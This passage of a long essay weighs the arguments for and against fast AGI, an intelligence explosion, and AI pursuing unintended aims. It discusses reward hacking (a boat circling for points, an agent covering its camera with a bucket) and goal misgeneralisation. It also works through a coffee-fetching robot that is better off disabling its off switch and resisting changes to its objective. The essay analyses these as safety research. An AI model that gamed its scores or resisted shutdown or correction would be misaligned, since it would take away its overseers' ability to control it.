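| Alarmed | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Agents would be "great at helping with AI research" by the end of 2025, and superhuman soon after | Early steps ran late; the main dates are still to come |

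The table is not a reliable guide to which side is right more often, because its examples are famous and people tend to remember spectacular mistakes. It is more useful for seeing the kinds of mistake forecasters make. Pinker and LeCun named something simple that language models could not do and inferred that larger models would not do it either. According to IT之家, Pinker admitted in September 2026 that he had underestimated how capable these models would become.

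LeCun has a partial excuse, because explaining the pushed table on a popular podcast created text that contained the answer. But models can also say what happens to a cup on a tray or a suitcase on a moving trolley, so they have learned more than his example. His prediction failed because he assumed that a model could learn a fact only if the text stated it explicitly. The physical skills he now emphasises are different, since a machine cannot demonstrate them by answering a question.

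Hinton and Musk made nearly the opposite mistake. They saw a machine do the central task of a job and expected it to take over the whole job soon. But reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and a car that handles ordinary traffic can still fail in a rare situation. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about timing but not direction.

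Marcus's record is harder to judge. He also predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and many users were disappointed when it came out in August 2025. Richard Sutton, a reinforcement-learning pioneer whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" encouraged faith in computing power, has since praised Marcus's criticism of language models. But models continued to improve after GPT-5, through new training methods as well as greater size. If scaling alone was never going to be enough, it is still unclear how much else was needed.

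Brookings' comment about AI research mostly described the agents of July 2025 and may have been fair then, but it was a mistake to infer from it that there was plenty of time. In the same commentary, Brookings claimed that scaling had "hit a wall" and that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023. METR's measurements over the following year don't fit this view well.

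According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier again at the start of 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that by August their timelines had become "slightly shorter" still. Frequent revisions let readers see what evidence would change a forecast, though they don't make it correct.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a prize of a million dollars. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. The Anthropic mathematician's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one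 of these problems, was still unverified when Common Dreams reported on it. OpenAI has claimed a result on another, the Navier–Stokes problem. If either result survives checking, AI will have achieved in 2026 something that at least a quarter of the panel thought unlikely by 2040.

### Time horizons and benchmark scores

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an agent completes at a given success rate. Time horizons have grown very fast. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, the 50% horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and over three and a half hours for GPT-5. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but added that its tasks cannot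 reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's figures therefore can no longer show whether the 50% horizon is still growing at the same rate.

The 80% horizon is much shorter and still within METR's range. For Mythos Preview it was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Before METR published this figure, the Forecasting Research Institute had begun asking its panel what the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, so the measured horizon had nearly reached the year-end forecast by 8 May, while the survey was still open.

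The median expert also gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland, who help run it, estimate that the METR horizon now doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If the 80% horizon grows at this pace, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026. The experts were therefore predicting a sharp and almost immediate slowdown on this measure. They may be right, since exponential growth always ends eventually.

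Scores on fixed tests have risen even faster. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and it must work out the rules and goal by acting. People can solve all of these environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The foundation used its standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test, for the September score. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

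The fairer score depends on the question. The 62.7% is better for comparing models, because the harness favours none of them. But a company using Astra can use OpenAI's memory features, and people also do better when they can take notes. LeCun could have cited this test in March as proof that AI can't learn unfamiliar tasks, but six months later it would have been poor evidence for him on either score. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

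FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch had by then corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but these changes can't explain such a large rise. In science, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that leading models exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

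The same report warns that particular abilities can appear suddenly even when average performance rises smoothly. For example, language models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. In some sense, the models already had the ability before anyone prompted them this way. So a failure today may reflect poor prompting as well as a lack of ability.

High benchmark scores refute specific claims that language models can't do something. They are weaker evidence that a model rivals people across nearly all intellectual tasks, because a benchmark needs a clear problem and an answer that somebody can check. Many people are paid largely to work out what the problem is, to notice that a client wants something other than what he asked for, or to act when nobody will know for a year whether they were right. METR's time horizons are similarly limited because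 they come mostly from software tasks, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do 16 hours of a lawyer's or a headteacher's work.

### Where machines still fall short

Robots are still far behind people at physical tasks. LeCun's comparison with an eight-year-old would apply to most housework, such as clearing a table in a kitchen the robot has never seen, and even the V-JEPA 2 arms often failed to grasp a box. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI says that nobody can yet build a machine with human-level performance across a broad range of physical tasks. But it finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to building one, and suggests that researchers may already have some or even most of the parts.

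Another weakness is learning on the job. Brookings lists continual learning, memory and generalisation beyond the training data among the limitations that made AAAI's respondents sceptical. A new employee makes fewer mistakes after six months because she has learned from the work, whereas a language model's parameters usually stay fixed once people start using it. The model can write notes and read them later, but it can omit what matters, and notes are a poor substitute for a skill. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that models have become much better at learning within a single task, but getting better at a job over several months requires them to retain what they learn.

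Agents also struggle to finish long computer tasks without help, as the gap between Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons shows. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI counted as successes for its research agents. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours review of evidence in both directions, includes AI's struggles to run a business. Running a business exposes several of these weaknesses at once, since the owner has to learn from customers, keep track of commitments for months and avoid any mistake that would bankrupt the business.

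Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, accepts that AI's abilities are uneven. He told an interviewer in spring 2026 that the company was "70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI, and that within a couple of years AI's weakest abilities would be good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. Marcus thinks the weaknesses are structural, because models fail when a problem differs too much from their training data, and says he has heard for 25 years that a little more data would fix this. Most benchmark news is about models' highest scores, but the two men disagree about the lowest. An agent that kept an unfamiliar company's books for a year, and needed less help as the year went on, would be better evidence for Brockman's view than another mathematics record.

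## Arguments that human-level AI would not quickly become superintelligent

Suppose somebody does build human-level AI. The leap premise says that superintelligence would follow soon after, usually because the machine would improve itself. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He reasoned as follows:

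- An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- So the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
- Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which he thought was beyond question, shows only that each machine could be better than the last, not how much better or how soon. Machines that scored 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on would improve forever without reaching 2. Good also started with a machine that already surpasses everyone, whereas the claim that human-level AI would quickly become superintelligent starts with one that only equals people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that an explosion may not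 follow if ideas get harder to find or if research is held back by a shortage of something other than intelligence.

### How long each doubling takes

Suppose a human-level system takes 12 months to double its capability, and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The second doubling takes 8.4 months and the third 5.9. However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. No real machine could keep doubling without limit, but ten doublings would make the system about a thousand times as capable. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, progress slows.

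| Each doubling takes | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 times as long as the last | about two weeks | 39 months |
| 0.95 times as long | 7.6 months | 8 years |
| the same time | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 times as long | about 5 years | 26 years |

A leap can be slow when the ratio is below 1, as the row for 0.95 shows, and quick when it is above 1. If the first doubling took one month and each later one took 1.2 times as long as the one before, ten doublings would take 26 months, less time than in the top row. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a "reproduction number", which is above 1 when the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be rapid when the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration.

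In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the ratio depends on E, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to the same level. Each doubling multiplies the speed by 2^E, but the next doubling requires twice as large a gain, so it takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. The ratio is about 0.7 if E is 1.5 and about 1.2 if E is 0.75.

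E combines two effects. Better algorithms directly affect how easily researchers find more of them, and they also make AI more capable, which lets it help with the research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% gain in efficiency directly speeds up improvement by 0.4%. It also makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up research by 0.2%. Then E is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% longer than the last. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that each 1% of capability speeds up research by 0.45%, E rises to 1.3 and each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last.

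### Whether ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that research has diminishing returns because people find the easy ideas first. Economists have good evidence for this. The chip industry needed about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar findings for industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and say that studies of AI software also find that E is below 1 if AI doesn't help with the research.

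This is a strong reason to expect progress to slow if the number of researchers is fixed. But if AI can do the research, that number can grow. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If companies could turn chips into researchers, they could have 18 times as many researchers in two and a half years. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on how well AI can replace human researchers, and on whether the AI researchers have everything else they need.

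François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras and later the first ARC test, offered a mathematical version of the argument in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each of which had a random value and required a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with the same amount of effort available, and picked the most valuable discoveries left. On average, the first researcher collected 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet then imagined an AI that studies AI and builds each finding into itself. Each finding makes the AI faster but is worth less than the last by a constant factor, so the AI's rate of progress falls toward zero.

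This argument depends mainly on the constant factor. If each discovery adds half as much as the one before, all of them together add only twice as much as the first, so the AI cannot pass a fixed ceiling. Chollet's simulation doesn't support a constant factor very well, since the value fell by 61% from the first researcher to the second but only by 21% from the second to the third. The model also doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Chollet acknowledged that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries were available, and that early burst might carry a machine far beyond people.

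Computer chess is an example of diminishing returns. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows that chess programs' Elo ratings rose in a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms grew exponentially. This counts against a sudden leap, because programs improved steadily as they passed the best humans. But steady progress can still lead to overwhelming superiority. A player rated 100 Elo points above another can expect to score 64%, and a player 800 points above can expect about 99%. At a hypothetical 50 points a year, a program would go from equality to an 800-point lead in 16 years.

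### Minds and their surroundings

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that intelligence cannot grow on its own because a mind develops together with a body, an environment and a culture. He wrote that a clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He compared improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't make the rest of the factory faster. He pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He also argued that AI is the work of a whole civilisation, so a single AI could not build something smarter than itself, just as a single person could not.

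The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Its reply to his point about IQ is convincing. The cleverest people have nearly the same brains as everybody else, so we can infer little from them about what a very different mind could do, just as we could infer little from the cleverest chimpanzee about whether humans can reach the Moon. The reply also cites AlphaGo Zero, a single program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything humans had learned about the game over centuries.

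Go is an unusually favourable case, though. The rules of the game are the program's entire environment, so it can generate as much experience as it needs. AI research also takes place largely inside computers, but testing a new training method on a large model can take many chips and a lot of time. This supports a narrower version of Chollet's argument. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

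MIRI allows for some of this in its reply. It imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology, and guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold. In a simple model where faster thinking shortens only part of the work, a 50-fold gain means the rest took only about 2% of the original time. If waiting for experiments took half the time, even infinitely fast thinkers could at most double the pace.

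Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. This shows that experiments need a lot of computing power, but nobody knows how far cleverer researchers could manage with less. A study that tried to measure whether research labour can replace computing power in experiments was inconclusive.

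Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements helped large models more than small ones. If this pattern is unavoidable, AI could discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for new data centres to benefit from them. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies were building large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a stronger reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they have.

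### Knowledge and change outside the computer

Pinker's point that a machine can learn some things only by observation and experiment matters more for medicine than for AI research. A superb scientist could choose better drugs to test, run many trials at once and learn more from old data, but to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, she would still have to wait five years. Alexander's reply about the steady improvement of GPT models is a reason to expect AI to keep getting better, but a more intelligent model would also have to wait for the trial's results.

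Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to speed up progress in "narrow" abilities than in broad ones. By "narrow" they mean abilities that improve algorithms, and probably also others whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. This could produce a machine that is far better than people in these fields but ordinary elsewhere. It would not meet the usual definition of superintelligence, but it could have much of the shorter list of abilities that a dangerous machine would need.

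Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to change how they work are separate stages, and that the later ones are slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. This view fits a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

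This is a good argument against expecting sudden economic change, but it only partly addresses the leap premise, which is about what a machine can do. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise. Slow adoption would slow the leap mainly by leaving AI companies with less money for chips. Public opposition could have a similar effect. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

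LeCun argued in Seoul that the technology is progressing too gradually for a sudden leap. But gradual progress can still be fast. In the example where each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, the machine improves smoothly and is a thousand times as capable after 39 months. According to 박, LeCun also said that today's AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions are a problem for his argument because AI research relies on these two skills most.

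### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the feedback is strong enough yet using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research resources both triple every year. On these figures, raising the score by one point through better algorithms takes about 15% more research effort, so the improvement can sustain itself only if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

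The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a staff survey Anthropic published in 2026, engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

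The calculation is fragile, as they acknowledge. They took the tripling of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year. That estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. However, the 9% is a gain in staff productivity, and research also needs computing power. If staff account for a third of the cost, as one estimate for training models suggests, research as a whole gains only about 3% per point. The most recent figure could be higher, though, because the 9% is an average over more than a year.

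The companies' other reports about themselves are hard to convert into research progress:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more code isn't necessarily better code.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models from 2025 had managed 50%.
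- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This measures what OpenAI spends on AI help, not what it gets in return, and the share may have started out tiny.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity deserve particular caution. In METR's experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported.

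AI could take over all AI research and still take longer over each improvement than over the last, so a forecast of automated research is not necessarily a forecast of faster progress. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the rate of combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency would triple by 2029.

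### An attempt at open-ended research

Most tests of AI research give agents a fixed score to improve, and agents have beaten experts at some of these tasks. Researchers also have to decide which questions and evidence matter, and when to abandon an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills using two unpublished papers. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

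The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers clearly failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas close to the original researchers' but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with hours left and more than half of the model budget unused. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and found many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

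Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When one leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Still, the rejections were not borderline, and Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. They have not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

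If AI agents can do the engineering but can't choose worthwhile research directions, human judgement becomes the bottleneck. AI would still speed up research by letting people test many more ideas, but the pace would depend on how quickly they could decide what to try and interpret the results. If an AI learned this kind of judgement, progress could then speed up sharply, even if the AI's benchmark scores had barely changed.

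### Many fast copies

Even if human-level AI would not quickly become superintelligent, it could still be dangerous in large numbers. *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that even if self-improvement soon runs into diminishing returns, AI could still "explode in terms of pervasiveness and power". Training a human expert takes decades, but a company can copy a trained model as soon as it has the chips to run the copy. Working day and night at five times a person's speed, 100,000 copies would do the work of about 2.2 million full-time employees.

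Large numbers don't always make up for a lack of ability. MIRI's reply to Chollet cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistakes. But some work divides into separate jobs, such as searching thousands of computer networks for weaknesses or writing to thousands of people to deceive them. For that kind of work, 100,000 competent copies could do more harm than one genius. Companies would also have a commercial reason to run that many, since each copy could do paid work.

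## The argument that machines have no aims of their own

Apart from accidents, a very capable AI system endangers people only if somebody misuses it or it pursues an aim that nobody intended. In his 2018 essay, Domingos calls misuse the central worry about AI and dismisses the idea that it might "spontaneously turn evil". He thinks that even if somebody discovered the Master Algorithm and machines became much more capable, they would be safe because people would still set their goals. He told National Geographic in 2015 that his gut feeling was somebody would do so "in our lifetime".

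### Goals that people set

In *The Master Algorithm*, Domingos divides every learning system into three parts. In a simple spam filter, they might be:

- The representation, which is the form that the filter's knowledge takes: a list of words, each with a weight.
- The evaluation function, which is the score that training tries to raise: the share of emails that the filter sorts correctly.
- The optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the weights to get a higher score.

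His own learner has the same parts. According to a review in OPS Journal, it scores a set of rules by how probable the rules are given the data. Slides for one of his talks, which IEEE hosts, add a "User-defined objective function". His argument depends on this user:

1. A learner does nothing except raise its evaluation function.
2. People choose the evaluation function.
3. A more powerful learner raises the same function further, but doesn't choose a different one.
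4. So even an extremely powerful learner only extends human will.

In the essay, Domingos gives the example of a program that looks for the shortest route to the airport. It may get better at finding routes, but its goal stays the same. He concludes that AI is "no more likely to turn against us than your hand is to slap you".

He is right that greater ability doesn't by itself change a system's goal. Making a chess program better at chess doesn't give it other interests. But a trained network does not necessarily pursue its evaluation function. Developers use the function during training to choose among possible networks, then release the network that scored well.

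*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Presumably the two aims had gone together during training, because opening a chest requires a key, so the score couldn't distinguish an agent pursuing chests from one pursuing keys. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent pursued a goal that nobody had asked for, even though it had no will of its own in any grand sense.

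Domingos answers this in the book by comparing training to breeding, and says that systems that fail to do what people want will die out. This is true if the failure shows up during training, but the key collector did well throughout its training and failed only afterwards.

### Raising a score in ways nobody intended

People can also choose the wrong evaluation function. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the evaluation function. The designers assumed that an agent collecting points would also try to win. Brookings recounts that the agent instead went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. OpenAI reported that it scored about 20% more than human players on average, although it kept hitting other boats and catching fire.

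Suppose, with invented numbers, that each target is worth 10 points. A boat that passes 40 targets on its way to the finish scores 400 points, and its race is then over. A boat that keeps circling three targets that reappear scores 30 points a lap, so its score passes 400 on the 14th lap. A weak learner might never discover this and would just try to race. A more powerful learner is more likely to discover it, so in this case more power leads to a result further from what people wanted.

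The worry predates machine learning's recent successes. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, Stuart Russell quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell complains that AI researchers study how to achieve objectives but say little about how to choose them.

Domingos himself warns in his essay that AI systems tend to give people "precisely what we asked for instead of what we actually wanted", and advises against telling a self-driving car to reach the airport on time at all costs. In the book, he describes a network that was meant to recognise horses but learned to recognise brown patches, because all the horses in its training pictures were brown. He regards such failures as stupidity that more intelligence would cure.

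More intelligence, or at least more varied pictures, would probably cure the confusion about horses. It would not help with the boat, because that agent was already intelligent enough to find the finish line. A more intelligent agent given the same scoring system would circle more effectively.

Thorstad offers a modern version of Domingos's example of curing cancer. Russell imagined people telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours to test its drugs. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, it refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He argues that people don't have to reduce their goals to a bare formula for such a system, because it already understands what they mean.

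This is a good reply to the older examples, which mostly involve very simple agents. But a chat shows only how a model answers questions about right and wrong, and a person can understand honesty and still cheat. Developers also still train language models with scores, such as whether a program passes its tests, and a program can pass them without doing what the customer wanted.

### Checking the answers

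Domingos's other safeguard is that people can check a machine's work. In the book, he says AI systems exist to solve problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, so people have by far the easier job.

Factorising large numbers is a good example. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said it took him three years of Sundays to find the factors. Anybody can check them by long multiplication in an hour, without trusting Cole or knowing how he did it. If a superintelligent machine produced the factors, they would be just as easy to check.

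Showing that a large program is safe is much harder than showing that it is unsafe, which takes only one input that makes it misbehave. Proving safety by testing would mean trying every possible input. Even a program that takes just one 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing a billion of them every second would take about 585 years.

Engineers can sometimes avoid this by proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. They could have the machine write the proof, since proofs are usually easier to check than to find. That would help, and it fits Domingos's argument. But somebody would still have to write the specification, and nobody knows how to state "does no harm" in a form that a proof can use.

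Policies are even harder to check. If a machine recommends a new pension system, people can check the arithmetic on the first day, but they are more worried about whether the system will work. They may have to wait 30 years to find out, and by then they can't undo the damage to those who have already retired.

Checking can also fail when a learner raises its score by changing what the check measures. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for minimizing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Anyone watching would notice this at once, so Domingos can fairly say that human checking works here. Checking is harder when people can't follow the work, and if machines become much more capable than people, they will do a lot of work like that.

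### Whether the wish to dominate comes from evolution

LeCun uses biology to reach the same conclusion as Domingos. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence helps to achieve goals but does not supply them. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which favoured those that survived and reproduced. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals to gain status, so we tend to associate it with dominance. AI systems did not evolve, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

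Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other clever animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun suggest the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than intelligence.

Pinker made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He wrote that no law turns intelligent beings into conquerors, and gave women as an example of highly intelligent beings who mostly lack the ambition to conquer. He also found it implausible that engineers could be brilliant enough to build a superintelligence yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it.

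This argument convincingly answers anyone who thinks a machine will want to rule simply because it is clever, but many people who worry about superintelligence don't think that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the worry widely known, holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal, as Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence*. Zador and LeCun's starting point, that intelligence doesn't bring ambition with it, is therefore close to one of Bostrom's own premises, which also implies that intelligence doesn't bring kindness.

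The contrast between machines and evolved creatures is also less sharp for language models, because they learn from text written by people, who did evolve. That text includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, and a model could imitate this behaviour without having a survival instinct.

### A robot that fetches coffee

Instrumental convergence doesn't require an instinct, because a machine that is switched off can't finish its task. Suppose a robot needs ten minutes to fetch a cup of coffee, with a 2% chance each minute that somebody switches it off. Its evaluation function counts only delivered coffee.

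| What the robot does | Chance that it delivers the coffee |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves its off switch alone | 0.98^10 ≈ 82% |
| Disables the switch, and nobody can respond | 100% |
| Disables the switch, with a 10% chance that people stop it | 90% |
| Disables the switch, with a 30% chance that people stop it | 70% |

The robot does better by disabling the switch whenever the chance that people stop it is below about 18%. It doesn't fear death, and nobody has programmed it to survive.

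In 2019, Russell used the example of a coffee-fetching robot to argue against LeCun in the comments under LeCun's post about the article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. In Russell's version, a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the best plan for fetching the coffee always includes pressing that button, and called this "a simple mathematical observation".

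Zador asked who had decided that attacking people was the best plan, since they might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves, which would put the coffee at risk. Russell replied that his answer was correct for the particular problem he had described. In *Apocalypse AI*, Shermer (2017) quotes a point similar to Zador's, that a machine that wants anything will have to live with rewards and punishments, including punishments from people.

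The table shows that both are right. Zador's objection applies to the last row, where people have a good chance of stopping the robot, and Russell's problem is like the second row. But the chance of stopping a machine depends partly on how capable it is, so Zador's argument is reassuring about today's robots and much less so about a machine that can outwit the people guarding it. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could protect itself without killing anyone, for instance by putting a force field around its switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a machine nobody can switch off.

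One of LeCun's replies was that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of an errand, but another commenter, Elliot Olds, had asked about an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market, and that task never ends.

LeCun's main reply was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. In the example, the designers could penalize the robot for disabling its switch. If a delivered coffee is worth 1 point, a penalty of 0.2 is enough, because disabling the switch gains the robot at most 0.18. LeCun also said that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, and he is right here, since 0.18 is much less than 1.

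The penalty would have to be larger for longer and more valuable tasks. If the chance of shutdown stayed at 2% a minute, somebody would almost certainly switch the robot off before it finished a 500-minute task. Avoiding shutdown would then be worth almost as much as the whole task, so a task worth 1,000 points would need a penalty of about 1,000. The designers would also have to describe everything they wanted to forbid, a difficulty that LeCun's guardrails face in world models. Richard Mallah, who works on AI safety, said in the exchange that there are too many such exceptions to list, and that companies have strong financial reasons to sell a system before it is safe enough.

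LeCun expected people to later correct mistakes they had missed at first. He said that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his own point, because a company full of clever people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun could reply that they had noticed and changed it, but Facebook's software had no way of resisting the change. A machine whose only objective is to get coffee has a reason to stop people from changing that objective, just as it has a reason to stop them from switching it off, so people can rely on correcting such a machine only while they can still force it to accept the change.

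LeCun proposed a second machine, to be used as a last resort, whose only purpose is to neutralise the first. He thought that with similar computing power the second machine would always win, because specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio took Russell's worry to be that these defenders could also have the wrong objectives, and would be armed. The plan also requires somebody to build the defender in time and give it enough computing power.

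Bengio concluded that everything depended on whether people could deal with the mismatch between machines' objectives and human values. He thought they might, but wasn't sure. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept that risk to humanity's existence. By then the argument was about how reliably engineers, companies and governments would set and correct machines' objectives, and had little to do with instincts.

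### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Alexander Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, complained in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the exchange was confused. He thought the participants should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given our beliefs about an agent's objective. Turner, Smith and colleagues had tried to answer a version of this question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

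They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a situation s is

((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

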